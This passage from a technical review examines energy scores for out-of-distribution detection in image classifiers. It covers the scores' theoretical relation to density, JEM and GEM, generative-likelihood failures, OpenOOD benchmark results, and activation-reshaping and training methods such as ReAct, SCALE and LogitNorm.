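Nobody can compute $Z$ for images, because the integral runs over every possible image. A detector doesn't need it, since $\log Z$ is the same for all inputs, so ranking inputs by energy is the same as ranking them by density. Wu, Ye and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Energy-Based Model for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, still justify the score by dropping $\log Z$ as a constant.

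Softmax confidence has no such link to density. The log confidence is the energy plus the largest logit, and substituting for the energy gives

$$\log \max_y p(y \mid x) = f^{\max}(x) - \log p(x) - \log Z$$

If two inputs have the same largest logit, the one with the lower density has the higher softmax confidence. Liu and colleagues therefore call softmax confidence a biased score. Their argument also requires the density to be high for inputs like the training images. They rely on training for this, since cross-entropy tends to lower the energy of those images.

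The formula for $p(x)$ is a definition that turns almost any function into a density. For example, if $E(x)$ is the average brightness of a picture, the equation for $\log p(x)$ still holds exactly, and dark pictures come out as more likely than bright ones. Whether $p(x)$ resembles the distribution of real pictures depends entirely on how $E$ was obtained.

The definition also requires $Z$ to be finite, which holds for images because their pixel values have a fixed range, but may not hold for unbounded inputs. Hein and colleagues showed that, far from the origin in a fixed direction, each logit of a ReLU network is linear in the distance $\alpha$, with the form $a_k\alpha + b_k$. If the largest slope is positive, the energy falls without limit and no density exists. With slopes of 0.3 and 0.1 and $b_k = 0$, the energy is −3.1 at $\alpha = 10$ and −15.0 at $\alpha = 50$, so the detector scores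 the more distant input as more familiar. Energy can reject far-away inputs only in directions where every logit eventually falls.

### What the training loss leaves open

Suppose a classifier is perfect, in the sense that its softmax probabilities equal the true class probabilities for every input. Its logits must then have the form

$$f_i(x) = \log p(x, i) + k(x)$$

where $p(x, i)$ is the true joint density of input and class, and $k(x)$ is any function of the input. This shift of all the logits cancels in the softmax formula but not in the energy:

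$$E(x) = -\log p(x) - k(x)$$

*Stabilized training of joint energy-based models and their practical applications* (2023) points out that a classifier's logits match an energy model of the data only if $k(x)$, the term added to all of an input's logits, is the same for every input. Cross-entropy cannot enforce this. If $k(x) = -2\log p(x)$, the energy becomes $\log p(x)$, so more likely inputs get higher energy, the reverse of the correct order. The loss, predictions and confidences do not change.

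A real network will not produce an arbitrary $k(x)$, but some shifts are easy to produce. The last layer of a typical classifier computes $f_i(x) = w_i \cdot h(x) + b_i$, where $h(x)$ is the feature vector from the previous layer and $w_i$ is the weight vector for class $i$. Adding the same vector $v$ to every $w_i$ shifts every logit by $v \cdot h(x)$ and changes no prediction. The starting weights and the optimiser determine which of these equivalent networks training produces. Any link between energy and density must therefore come from the architecture and the training procedure.

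### How a training step moves the energy

As in the earlier example with logits 2, 1 and 0, a cross-entropy step of size $\eta$ on the logits of an input with label $y$ raises the correct one by $\eta(1 - p_y)$ and lowers every other by $\eta p_i$. When one logit rises slightly, $-E$ rises by $p_i$ times as much. Adding up the contributions gives

$$\Delta(-E) \approx \eta\Big(p_y - \sum_i p_i^2\Big)$$

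If the classifier gives probabilities of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 and the first class is correct, the bracket is 0.8 − 0.66 = 0.14, so the energy falls. If it makes a confident mistake, giving 0.9 to the wrong class and 0.1 to the correct one, the bracket is 0.1 − 0.82 = −0.72, so the energy rises.

Suppose the network's probabilities for some input are exactly right, so that inputs like it carry label $i$ with frequency $p_i$. The average of $p_y$ over those labels is then $\sum_i p_i^2$, so the bracket averages to zero and the steps cancel. Training therefore changes the energy only while the class probabilities are wrong. This does not depend on how common the input is, which is what a density has to capture. Photographs with one clear label are a special case, because the probability of the correct label never quite reaches 1 and the energy keeps falling, more and more slowly.

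The changes to the logits add up to $\eta(1 - \sum_i p_i) = 0$, so a step spreads the logits apart or draws them together without changing their sum. The effect on the energy is easier to see after splitting it into two parts. Since $\log p_i = f_i + E$ for every class, averaging over the $K$ classes gives

$$E(x) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i} \log p_i(x) \;-\; \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i} f_i(x)$$

For the logits 5, 1 and 0, the average log probability is −3.02 and the average logit is 2. Subtracting the second from the first gives the energy, −5.02. The average log probability depends only on the softmax output and becomes more negative as the probabilities of the other classes fall. Only the average logit contains information that softmax discards.

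Training with plain gradient descent and weight decay, a common penalty on large weights, should keep that average logit close to a constant. The cross-entropy gradients for the weight vectors $w_i$ sum to zero across classes, so gradient descent doesn't change the sum of these vectors, and weight decay shrinks it. With optimisers that rescale each weight's gradient separately, such as Adam, the updates no longer sum to zero. When the average logit is nearly constant, the energy mostly reflects how far the logits spread apart.

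Under those conditions, pairs such as 10, 2, 0 and 5, −3, −5, which have identical probabilities but very different energies, would be rare. Liu and colleagues' example, with energies of −11.19 for a CIFAR-10 photograph and −7.11 for a house number, doesn't require such a pair. If the ten logits summed to zero and nine of them were equal, the corresponding confidences would be 0.99996 and 0.997. The energies are further apart than the confidences, but both scores rank the photograph as more likely to be in-distribution. Where energy ranks inputs better than confidence does, much of the gain may come from using all the class probabilities instead of only the largest.

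Nothing in the loss pushes up the energies of OOD inputs, which are absent from training. Their energies change only because training updates the weights that process every input. Training begins with logits near zero, which gives a ten-class network an energy of about −2.3 on every input. The house number's energy of −7.11 is far lower, so training seems to have lowered it too, but by less than it lowered the photograph's.

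### A case where the density is known

Morteza and Li (2021), in *Provable Guarantees for Understanding Out-of-distribution Detection*, worked out when the energy does match the density. They assumed that the inputs of each class follow a Gaussian distribution, that all classes are equally common, and that they share one covariance matrix $\Sigma$. The best possible classifier can then use the logits

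$$f_i(x) = -\tfrac{1}{2}(x - \mu_i)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (x - \mu_i)$$

where $\mu_i$ is the mean of class $i$. The energy from these logits equals minus the log density up to a constant. But the quadratic term $x^\top \Sigma^{-1} x$ is the same for every class, so it can go without any effect on the class probabilities. What remains is linear in $x$:

$$f'_i(x) = \mu_i^\top \Sigma^{-1} x - \tfrac{1}{2}\mu_i^\top \Sigma^{-1} \mu_i$$

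With one-dimensional inputs and two classes centred at −2 and 2 with variance 1, the two sets of logits give these energies:

| $x$ | True density | Softmax confidence | Energy, quadratic logits | Energy, linear logits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.054 | 0.50 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| 2 | 0.20 | 0.9997 | 0.0 | −2.0 |
| 4 | 0.027 | above 0.9999 | 2.0 | −6.0 |
| 10 | 2.5 × 10⁻¹⁵ | above 0.9999 | 32.0 | −18.0 |

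The input at 10 lies eight standard deviations from the nearest class mean. The quadratic logits give it by far the highest energy of the four inputs, but the linear logits give it the lowest, so a detector using the linear logits would accept it most readily. Softmax confidence also fails on it. The linear energy catches only one low-density input, the one at 0, between the classes.

Morteza and Li present the linear logits as a counterexample, but an ordinary network also produces linear logits, because its last layer is linear in the features and cannot produce the quadratic term. With any linear last layer, $-E$ is a convex function of the features, so the detector rejects feature vectors inside a convex region and accepts everything outside it. A density threshold for a single cluster instead accepts a region around the cluster and rejects what lies beyond. An energy detector therefore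 depends on unfamiliar inputs producing features that don't give any class a large logit.

Morteza and Li's remedy, GEM, estimates the class means and the covariance from the features of the training images and uses the quadratic logits. On the six OOD sets from the 2020 tests, GEM lowered the average FPR95 on CIFAR-100 from 73.60% for plain energy to 57.03%. On CIFAR-10 it raised FPR95 from 33.01% to 37.21%, although AUROC improved from 91.88% to 93.23%. In the same comparison, the Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class had an almost identical FPR95 of 57.01% on CIFAR-100 and 36.96% on CIFAR-10, so matching the density exactly brought no measurable gain. The two scores are close because the logarithm of a sum of $K$ exponentials differs from the largest exponent by at most $\log K$.

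GEM's proofs cover less than the word "guarantee" suggests. One lemma shows that GEM makes the same decisions as an "ideal" detector, which Morteza and Li define as one that thresholds the density of the ID data. This establishes that GEM ranks inputs by density, but not that doing so produces the fewest errors. The lemma also assumes that the features are Gaussian, and it provides no support for plain energy.

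Their main theorem also assumes that the OOD inputs are Gaussian with the same covariance. It bounds the gap between the average GEM scores of ID and OOD inputs, where the score is the sum of exponentials before the logarithm is taken. The gap is at most $\sum_i \alpha_i$, where $\alpha_i$ is half the Mahalanobis distance between the OOD mean and the mean of class $i$. It therefore vanishes as the OOD data move onto the classes. The average OOD score tends to zero as the OOD data move away from them.

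However, a gap between averages does not determine an error rate. In 512 dimensions, the average of an ID input's exponential term for its own class is $2^{-256}$, or about $10^{-77}$, so the gap is tiny even when the detector separates the two groups perfectly. In simulations with 512-dimensional Gaussian features, FPR95 fell as the OOD data moved away from the classes. It was higher with 100 classes than with 10, which fits the results on real images, where every method did worse on CIFAR-100 than on CIFAR-10. FPR95 also rose with the number of dimensions when the distance stayed fixed.

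### Training the energy as a density

A network can learn an energy that is meant to be a density. Grathwohl, Duvenaud and colleagues (2019), in *Your Classifier is Secretly an Energy Based Model*, did this a year before the energy score appeared. They observed that the logits of any classifier define a joint density of inputs and labels, and they called a classifier trained on this basis a joint energy-based model, or JEM. JEM training maximises

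$$\log p(x, y) = \log p(y \mid x) + \log p(x)$$

The $\log p(y \mid x)$ term is ordinary cross-entropy. Adding $\log p(x)$ removes the freedom to shift the logits, because a shift that varies from input to input now changes the objective. Its gradient with respect to the network's weights $\theta$ is

$$\frac{\partial \log p(x)}{\partial \theta} = \mathbb{E}_{x' \sim p}\left[\frac{\partial E(x')}{\partial \theta}\right] - \frac{\partial E(x)}{\partial \theta}$$

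Following this gradient lowers the energy of the real image $x$ and raises the energy of images $x'$ drawn from the model's own density. Cross-entropy lacks this second effect. If the network gives low energy to images that look nothing like the training data, such images should turn up among the samples, and training then raises their energy.

Drawing the samples is the hard part. Grathwohl and colleagues took 20 sampling steps per training update. Each step changes the pixels slightly in the direction that lowers the energy and adds a little random noise. Most sampling runs continued from one of 10,000 stored earlier samples, and 5% started from noise. Such a short procedure only approximates the model's density. Training also diverged regularly, and they had to restart it with lower learning rates or stronger regularisation. The finished CIFAR-10 model classified 92.9% of test images correctly,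 against 95.8% for a standard network of the same type.

According to *Joint Classification and Generation on Tabular Data* (2026), later work has made JEM training more stable and less compute-intensive, whether it keeps the sampling loop or replaces it with a trained generator, but almost all of this work concerns images.

The next table gives AUROCs for networks trained on CIFAR-10. The JEM and ordinary softmax figures come from Grathwohl and colleagues, and the energy figures from Liu and colleagues. CelebA is a dataset of celebrity face photos.

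| Network and score | SVHN | CIFAR-100 | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|
| JEM, density | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.75 |
| JEM, softmax confidence | 0.89 | 0.87 | 0.79 |
| Ordinary network, softmax confidence | 0.93 | 0.85 | 0.62 |
| Ordinary network, energy | 0.91 | 0.87 | 0.78 |

JEM's log density is its negative energy minus a constant, so the top and bottom rows apply the same formula to two networks. On SVHN, JEM, which was trained to make its energy a density, scored 0.67, while the network trained only to classify scored 0.91. If energy worked because it follows the density, JEM should have scored higher. JEM's softmax confidence also beat its density on all three datasets.

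The comparison is imperfect because the networks differ in size and details, JEM only approximates its objective, and nobody can compute $Z$ to measure directly how good JEM's density is. Still, the comparison counts against the density explanation. Liu and colleagues include the two JEM rows in their own comparison but omit the ordinary network's softmax confidence, which was the best of the four on SVHN and the worst on CelebA.

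### Accurate densities can rank inputs wrongly

Some generative models that compute their densities exactly did worse than JEM, so a poor approximation may not fully explain JEM's bad result. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, trained Glow on CIFAR-10. Glow converts images into random noise by reversible steps, so its density is computable. It gave SVHN house numbers a higher likelihood than CIFAR-10 test images, averaging 2.39 bits per dimension against 3.46 (lower means more likely).

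Under the model trained on CIFAR-10, house-number images (SVHN) had an average log density about 3,300 bits higher than CIFAR-10 images, or roughly 1.1 bits for each of an image's 3,072 pixel values. The whole distribution of scores had shifted, so a few outliers don't explain the gap. It also appeared in two other types of generative model, persisted throughout training, and remained after averaging over five separately trained models. A model trained on SVHN, however, correctly gave CIFAR-10 images a lower likelihood.

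Nalisnick and colleagues traced the effect to simple pixel statistics. The house-number images in SVHN have roughly the same average pixel values as CIFAR-10 images but vary less in all three colour channels, so SVHN, in their words, "sits inside of" CIFAR-10. A density that peaks near the average picture favours the dataset whose images lie closer to it. Suppose a model treated an image's 3,072 values as independent Gaussians with variance 1. Images from a second dataset with the same mean and variance 0.8 would have a natural-log density about 307 higher on average than images that matched the model, whatever the pictures showed.

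The derivation relies on a second-order approximation and a restricted version of Glow, but its predictions matched test results. Moving pixels towards grey raised the likelihood of both datasets, and images of a single constant colour had the highest likelihood, at 0.59 bits per dimension.

So an input can have a high density even though the distribution would almost never produce it. In the Gaussian example, the image with the highest density has every value at zero, but samples lie about $\sqrt{3072} \approx 55$ away from it. Grathwohl and colleagues reasoned that the log density should change steeply around an isolated peak, so they scored inputs by that steepness. This raised JEM's AUROC on SVHN from 0.67 to 0.83, which is still below the AUROC of its softmax confidence.

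Liu and colleagues cite the failure of generative densities as a reason to use a classifier's energy instead. This is hard to reconcile with their claim that the energy is aligned with the density. If the alignment were exact, energy would fail in the same way and accept house numbers (SVHN) more readily than CIFAR-10 images. Energy does far better on SVHN than Glow, whose density had an AUROC of only 0.05 in Grathwohl and colleagues' tests. This is probably because a classifier's energy is not a density of pixels.

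### What a detector would need to estimate

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, argue that even a perfect density of the ID data is the wrong target. The quantity of interest is the probability that an input is OOD, and by Bayes' rule the odds are

$$\frac{p(\text{OOD} \mid x)}{p(\text{ID} \mid x)} = \frac{p(x \mid \text{OOD})}{p(x \mid \text{ID})} \cdot \frac{p(\text{OOD})}{p(\text{ID})}$$

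A density model gives only $p(x \mid \text{ID})$, not $p(x \mid \text{OOD})$. Suppose the ID data follow a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1, and the detector knows this exactly. If the OOD data have mean 2 and variance 1, scoring by density gives an AUROC of 0.86, while ranking smaller values of $x$ as more likely ID gives 0.92, the best possible. If the OOD data instead have mean 0 and standard deviation 0.5, a one-dimensional analogue of SVHN against CIFAR-10, the same density score gives 0.30, far worse than guessing.

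Li and colleagues add that density depends on how the data are represented. A brightness $u$ spread evenly between 0 and 1 has the same density at every value, but if the file stores $u^2$ instead, dark values have the highest density. The ratio of the in-distribution density to the OOD density does not change, because both change by the same factor. Density alone is the right score only if OOD inputs are spread evenly over the input space in the coordinates the model uses, and unfamiliar photographs are not spread evenly over all possible pixel patterns.

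Every score has this problem. For any score, OOD data could fall only where the score is as high as it is for the most familiar ID inputs, and the detector would accept all of them. A score can therefore be good only under some assumption about what the OOD inputs will be like.

In one experiment, Li and colleagues fitted a Gaussian to each class's features in a network trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, much as GEM and the Mahalanobis distance do. They then deliberately worsened the fit by moving the covariance matrix step by step towards the identity matrix. As the likelihood of the ID data fell, detection improved, with the AUROC on ImageNet-OOD, a set of similar photographs from other classes, rising at every step.

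Li and colleagues criticise classifier-based scores because training teaches a network features that separate its own classes, which need not separate those classes from anything else. They trained a small network to tell automobiles from trucks, and it labelled pictures of dogs as trucks with the same spread of confidence as for real trucks. When they trained another network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, its features for dogs overlapped almost entirely with those for cats, and the Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 0.537.

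Since the logits are computed from the features, no score based on logits, including energy, can separate two inputs with the same features. To estimate how much this matters in larger networks, Li and colleagues trained a linear classifier on the features of both ImageNet and OOD images, which a real detector could not do. Even with that help, the classifier did not fully separate the two on ImageNet-OOD, and the error was still over 5% for a very large model pre-trained on internet images. A nonlinear classifier might do better with the same features, so calling this error irreducible, as they do, is too strong. Still, the result suggests that changing the formula for the score can bring only limited improvement.

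Li and colleagues also object that scores based on logits confuse uncertainty about which class an input belongs to with uncertainty about whether it belongs to any. They tested how well such scores distinguish ImageNet-OOD images from ImageNet photographs that contain objects from several classes. The AUROC was only about 0.6, lower than for ordinary ImageNet photographs.

In principle, energy should be less prone than softmax confidence to mistaking ambiguous ID images for unfamiliar ones, since the logits 5, 5, 0 and 5.69, 0, 0 have the same energy. But training tends to center each input's logits around zero, and these two sets have different averages. Subtracting the average from each gives an energy of −2.4 for the undecided input and −3.8 for the confident one, so an ambiguous ID image can get a high energy score, as an unfamiliar one would.

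Li and colleagues conclude that detecting OOD inputs with a classifier trained only on ID data is misspecified, with no easy fix. Their examples show that such a detector comes with no guarantee, but not that it is useless, because a score can measure something other than whether an input is OOD and still correlate with it. Plain energy had AUROCs between 85% and 98% on the six OOD sets for CIFAR-10, and Li and colleagues report that pre-training on many classes generally improves detection. Their argument does mean that we can't infer from such results that the score will work on a new kind of input.

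Training on known outliers brings the energy closer to the right quantity. Bitterwolf and colleagues derived an ideal fine-tuned energy that depends only on $p(\text{in} \mid x)$, a form of the odds above, with the training outliers standing in for all OOD data. This energy no longer represents a density. If one ID image is a hundred times as likely as another and neither resembles the outliers, both have an ideal energy at the lower margin.

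The quality of the estimate depends on the outliers used in training. Li and colleagues tested this with a classifier that has an extra class for unfamiliar inputs, a method that Bitterwolf and colleagues had found to perform much like energy fine-tuning. They trained the classifier on two CIFAR-100 classes, keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as the unfamiliar examples. It then labelled bottles and cans as unfamiliar, but not hamsters and mice, which are more like porcupines than cups.

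## How energy scores fared on images (2021 to 2026)

Liu and colleagues introduced the energy score with tests on small images and mostly easy OOD data. In larger tests since then, its advantage over softmax confidence has been smaller and less consistent. Energy usually helps when the OOD images show quite different subject matter from the training images, but rarely when they show similar classes. On some types of network, it does much worse than softmax confidence.

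### The OpenOOD benchmarks

OpenOOD is an open-source framework that runs many detectors on the same networks and datasets so that their results can be compared. Its first version, from 2022, mostly used small images, and some of its training outliers belonged to the same categories as its test outliers, which made the task too easy for methods that train on outliers. In *OpenOOD v1.5*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023) removed this overlap, extended the tests on ImageNet and compared 40 methods. They trained each of the smaller networks three times and tuned the detectors' settings on separate validation images. They left out OOD sets with obvious image artefacts, such as the resized LSUN scenes, where energy had shown its largest improvement in FPR95 over softmax confidence on CIFAR-10 in 2020.

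OpenOOD divides the OOD images into near and far groups. For CIFAR-10, the near group contains CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, which also show particular objects, and the far group contains handwritten digits, house numbers, textures and scenes. ImageNet has so many classes that similarity of content is hard to judge, so Zhang and colleagues grouped its OOD sets by how hard they were for detectors. Its near group contains SSB-hard, with 49,000 images from 980 other categories of the larger ImageNet-21K collection, and NINCO, with 5,879 images its creators selected by hand.

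The comparison includes a third score, the maximum logit $f^{\max}(x)$. The table gives AUROCs in percent. ImageNet-200 is a 200-class subset of ImageNet.

| ID data and OOD group | Softmax confidence | Maximum logit | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, near | 88.03 | 87.52 | 87.58 |
| CIFAR-10, far | 90.73 | 91.10 | 91.21 |
| ImageNet-200, near | 83.34 | 82.90 | 82.50 |
| ImageNet-200, far | 90.13 | 91.11 | 90.86 |
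| ImageNet, near | 76.02 | 76.46 | 75.89 |
| ImageNet, far | 85.23 | 89.57 | 89.47 |

Energy beat softmax confidence by a wide margin only on ImageNet's far group, where it scored 4.2 points higher. On CIFAR-10, the two were effectively tied, because the gap was smaller than the variation in energy's results between training runs (standard deviations of 0.46 near and 0.92 far). On ImageNet-200's near group, energy scored 0.8 points lower, a small but probably real difference, since the standard deviations were below 0.1. Energy did a little better on CIFAR-100, with 80.91% against 80.27% on the near group and 79.77% against 77.76% on the far group.

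Energy and the maximum logit differ by at most 0.6 points in the table, so on these networks most of energy's gain over softmax confidence comes from using the largest logit without normalising it. The sum over the other classes adds little.

All three scores are weak on near-OOD images, with AUROCs of about 76% on ImageNet. *CORE* (2026) gives a reason that applies to every score computed from logits. The logits don't depend on any part of the features that is perpendicular to all the class weights. For example, if a network has three features and its class weights use only the first two, inputs with features (3, 0, 0) and (3, 0, 9) have identical logits. The third feature could show that the second input is unfamiliar, but it has no effect on any logit-based score.

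Zhang and colleagues also ran a stricter test in which images with covariate shift, such as corrupted photographs and drawings of ImageNet's classes, counted as familiar. The near-OOD AUROC on ImageNet fell by more than 10 points for most detectors, and from 76.02% to 60.79% for softmax confidence. These detectors therefore respond to changes in appearance as well as to new classes.

### Why the best score depends on the network

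*Out-of-Distribution Detection with Adaptive Top-K Logits Integration* (2025) shows that the three scores differ by a single term. Write

$$R(x) = \log\Big(1 + \sum_{i \neq \max} e^{f_i(x) - f^{\max}(x)}\Big)$$

where the sum runs over every class except the leading one. The term is near zero when one logit dominates and reaches $\log K$ when all $K$ logits are equal. With higher scores meaning more familiar, the three scores are

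$$\log \text{softmax confidence} = -R(x), \qquad \text{maximum logit} = f^{\max}(x), \qquad -E(x) = f^{\max}(x) + R(x)$$

Strong competition from other classes therefore makes an input look more out-of-distribution under softmax confidence but more in-distribution under energy. The effect can be large on ImageNet, because $R$ can reach $\log 1000 \approx 6.9$, compared with 2.3 for ten classes.

Suppose one image has a leading logit of 10, a hundred other classes at 6 and the remaining 899 at about −0.7, while a second has a leading logit of 11 and all other classes near zero. Both sets of logits average zero. The second image has the higher maximum logit and the higher confidence, 0.98 against 0.35. But the first has slightly lower energy, −11.05 against −11.02, because its hundred competing classes add about 1.05 to $-E$. The energy score therefore ranks the first image as more familiar.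 Whether that is a mistake depends on whether unfamiliar images tend to activate many classes weakly, which varies between networks.

*Out-of-Distribution Detection with Adaptive Top-K Logits Integration* tested three image networks and found that adding $R$ worked best for MobileNetV3, subtracting it worked best for ResNet-50d, and leaving it out worked best for a Swin Transformer. MobileNet and ResNet are convolutional networks, which apply small learned filters across the image. Transformers split the image into patches and learn how much each patch should influence the others.

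Gursoy and Mansard (2026), in *TriScore*, found larger differences when they ran the OpenOOD tests for ImageNet on two convolutional networks, ResNet-50 and RegNet, and two transformers, ViT-B/16 and Swin-T. The table gives the average of the near and far AUROCs, in percent:

| Score | ResNet-50 | RegNet | ViT-B/16 | Swin-T |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 80.63 | 87.13 | 79.78 | 81.53 |
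| Maximum logit | 83.02 | 91.86 | 75.92 | 80.23 |
| Energy | 82.68 | 92.09 | 70.70 | 77.27 |

Energy was the best of the three scores on RegNet, but it trailed softmax confidence by 9 points on ViT-B/16 and by 4 points on Swin-T. On both transformers, softmax confidence, which subtracts $R$, did best, followed by the maximum logit, which ignores $R$, and then energy, which adds it. The order was reversed on RegNet. Averaged over the four networks, energy reached 80.7%, softmax confidence 82.3% and the maximum logit 82.8%.

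*CORE* describes logit-based scores as the most consistent group across architectures in its own benchmarks. In Gursoy and Mansard's results, softmax confidence fits that description, varying by 7 points between networks, but energy does not, varying by 21. For someone with no OOD images to test a score on, softmax confidence or the maximum logit is therefore less risky than energy.

How a network is trained also affects detection. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, 2026) tested 21 detectors on 56 ResNet-50 networks that differed only in their ImageNet training, using eight sets of OOD images. Averaged over the detectors, detection improved with classification accuracy up to the standard network's 76.2%, then declined slightly. The particular pairing of network and detector explained 21% of the variation in AUROC, far more than the choice of either alone.

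Krumpl and colleagues trace the decline partly to training methods that blend images together, such as MixUp and CutMix. These methods raise accuracy but compress the features and narrow the range of the largest logits, so familiar and unfamiliar images overlap more. Scores that depend mainly on the network's outputs degrade most, and they also tend to reject familiar images that the network mislabels. For softmax confidence, the average AUROC against OOD images was 90.7% for correctly classified familiar images and 67.7% for misclassified ones.

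Energy also lost to another score on medical images. *MARVEL* (2026) trains a network on three medical image collections in which some classes have far fewer examples than others, then compares several scores on the trained network. Softmax confidence had the highest AUROC on all three, at 90.9%, 85.2% and 91.7%. Energy came second, 2.7, 2.2 and 6.6 points lower. These figures come from one specialised training method, so they may not hold for ordinary networks trained on the same images.

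### Reshaping the activations before computing the energy

Several repairs change the features just before the last layer and then compute the energy as usual. They need no retraining. ReAct, a method from 2021, targets unfamiliar images that produce a few abnormally large activations, which can push up a logit on their own. It replaces each activation $h_j$ with

$$\min(h_j, c)$$

where $c$ is a limit chosen from the activations of ID images.

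Suppose a network has three features and two classes. The first logit is the sum of the features and the second is always zero. A familiar image has features (2, 2, 1), giving logits of 5 and 0 and an energy of −5.01. An unfamiliar image has features (0.2, 0.2, 6), giving logits of 6.4 and 0 and an energy of −6.40, so the detector ranks it as more familiar. Capping each feature at $c = 2$ doesn't change the familiar image's features, but the unfamiliar image's become (0.2, 0.2, 2). Its energy rises to −2.49, so the detector now ranks it as less familiar.

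ASH, from 2023, sets the smallest activations to zero and rescales the rest. SCALE, a later variant, drops the pruning and multiplies all of an image's activations by $e^r$, where

$$r = \frac{\text{sum of all activations}}{\text{sum of the largest activations}}$$

and "largest" means a fixed top share of the units. If the largest activations make up half of the total, $r$ is 2 and the factor is 7.4. If they make up 80%, $r$ is 1.25 and the factor is 3.5. A logit of 5 then becomes 36.9 in one case and 17.5 in the other (ignoring the constant added by the last layer). SCALE therefore lowers the energy most for images whose activations are spread across many units, and less for images that depend on a few.

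The next table gives the AUROCs Zhang and colleagues measured for ReAct and ASH. It also includes LogitNorm, a training method described below.

| Method | CIFAR-10, near | CIFAR-10, far | ImageNet, near | ImageNet, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy | 87.58 | 91.21 | 75.89 | 89.47 |
| ReAct | 87.11 | 90.42 | 77.38 | 93.67 |
| ASH | 75.27 | 78.49 | 78.17 | 95.74 |
| LogitNorm | 92.33 | 96.74 | 74.62 | 91.54 |

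On ImageNet, ReAct gained 4.2 points over plain energy on the far group and ASH gained 6.3, but both gained much less on the near group. On CIFAR-10, ReAct made no clear difference and ASH lost more than 12 points.

The gains also depend on the network. In Gursoy and Mansard's tests, SCALE raised the average AUROC on ResNet-50 from 82.7% to 88.9%, but lowered it on ViT-B/16 from 70.7% to 67.0% and on Swin-T from 77.3% to 70.7%. ReAct raised the energy score's AUROC on both transformers, by 6.8 and 4.7 points, but lowered it by 8.5 points on RegNet. ASH's AUROC on ViT-B/16 was 52.4%, barely better than guessing. Zhang and colleagues suspect that most such methods are tailored to convolutional networks like ResNet.

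Krumpl and colleagues' results support this suspicion and extend it to training. SCALE had the best average rank of the 21 detectors, at 5.15, but SCALE, ReAct and ASH all did best, or nearly best, on the plainly trained ResNet-50. Newer training recipes change the activation patterns these detectors depend on. More varied training images can still help. When Zhang and colleagues combined ASH with AugMix, which trains the network on mixtures of distorted copies of each image, near-OOD AUROC on ImageNet rose from 78.2% to 82.2%, the best in their comparison. The same training raised the AUROC of softmax confidence by only 1.5 points.

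Any fixed way of reshaping features assumes something about what unfamiliar images look like, and that assumption can be specific to one kind of image. Li and colleagues, for example, picked the directions in a ViT-S/16 network's features that best separated ImageNet from ImageNet-OOD. The Mahalanobis distance along those directions detected ImageNet-OOD better, but detected textures and the nature photographs of iNaturalist worse.

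### Training with a constant logit norm

LogitNorm, from 2022, addresses a cause of overconfidence that arises during training. Once a network classifies an image correctly, training can reduce the cross-entropy loss further by scaling up all the logits. This makes the network more confident without changing its ranking of the classes. For example, if the logits are 2, 1 and 0 and the first class is correct, the loss is 0.41. Multiplying the logits by five reduces the loss to 0.007.

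LogitNorm removes this incentive by dividing the logits by their length before computing the loss:

$$\hat{f}(x) = \frac{f(x)}{\tau\,\lVert f(x)\rVert}, \qquad \lVert f(x)\rVert = \sqrt{\sum_i f_i(x)^2}$$

Here $\tau$ is a small positive constant. With $\tau = 0.1$, the logits 2, 1 and 0 have length 2.24 and become 8.94, 4.47 and 0. The logits 10, 5 and 0 become the same three numbers, so the loss is 0.011 in both cases. The network can reduce the loss only by changing the relative sizes of the logits.

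On CIFAR-10, LogitNorm had the highest far-OOD AUROC in Zhang and colleagues' table, 96.7%, compared with 90.7% for softmax confidence on an ordinarily trained network. Its near-OOD AUROC was 92.3%, compared with 88.0% for the same baseline. On ImageNet, LogitNorm did slightly worse than both softmax confidence and energy on near-OOD inputs. On far-OOD inputs, it beat energy by 2 points but did worse than ReAct. For ImageNet, Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned an existing network for 30 epochs when no official model was available. They suggest that training methods may need larger networks or longer training at this scale.

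When a network is trained with LogitNorm, the energy of its raw logits may be a poor guide to whether an image is familiar, because the loss ignores the length of the logits. For example, the logits 2, 1 and 0 and the logits 10, 5 and 0 have the same loss, but their raw energies are −2.41 and −10.01. The loss doesn't favor the lower energy for familiar images. Later work on graphs also controls the length of the logits.

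### Outliers made from the training images

In the OpenOOD tests, the benefit of training on outliers depended heavily on which outliers were used. Outlier exposure used training outliers similar to TinyImageNet. With CIFAR-100, it scored 88.3% on the near group, which includes TinyImageNet, while plain energy scored 80.9%. On the far group, its lead was under 2 points. With ImageNet-200, it scored 89.0% on the far group, below plain energy's 90.9%.

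In *Revisiting Energy-Based Model for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024), Wu and colleagues replace collected outliers with altered copies of the training images, which is useful in fields such as medical or industrial imaging, where suitable outliers are scarce. The alterations include rotation and Sobel filtering, which turns a picture into a map of its edges. Wu and colleagues treat the altered images as lying between familiar and unfamiliar ones. In a projection of the network's features for CIFAR-10, rotated images do fall between the originals and images from other datasets.

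The method fine-tunes a classifier for ten epochs to give the original images low energy and the altered copies higher energy. The earlier loss sets a separate energy limit for each group. Wu and colleagues replace it with a loss based on the energy difference between the groups, which they call an energy barrier. They reason that if unfamiliar images lie beyond the altered ones, a barrier that separates the altered images from the originals should also separate the unfamiliar images. They prove that the barrier improves separation under an assumption about these energies. In the abstract, they report accuracy better than or similar to that of the best existing methods, but in the introduction they claim a large margin over them.

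The approach has a drawback when appearance is expected to change after deployment. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that a rotated image can still show the same class. Training the network to give rotated images higher energy may therefore make it reject familiar objects in unusual positions. Zhang and colleagues found the same weakness in most detectors.

Energy can also help to clean a collection of outliers. Unlabelled images from the web often include some that belong to the training classes, and training on these as outliers teaches the network to treat familiar classes as unfamiliar. *Predictive Sample Assignment for Semantically Coherent Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Peng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) sorts the unlabelled images by energy. Low-energy images join the labelled training data, high-energy images serve as outliers, and the network ignores the rest. Because energies have no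 fixed range, the method sets both cutoffs at chosen quantiles of the labelled images' energies, after an initial period of training.

### Unknown requests in text

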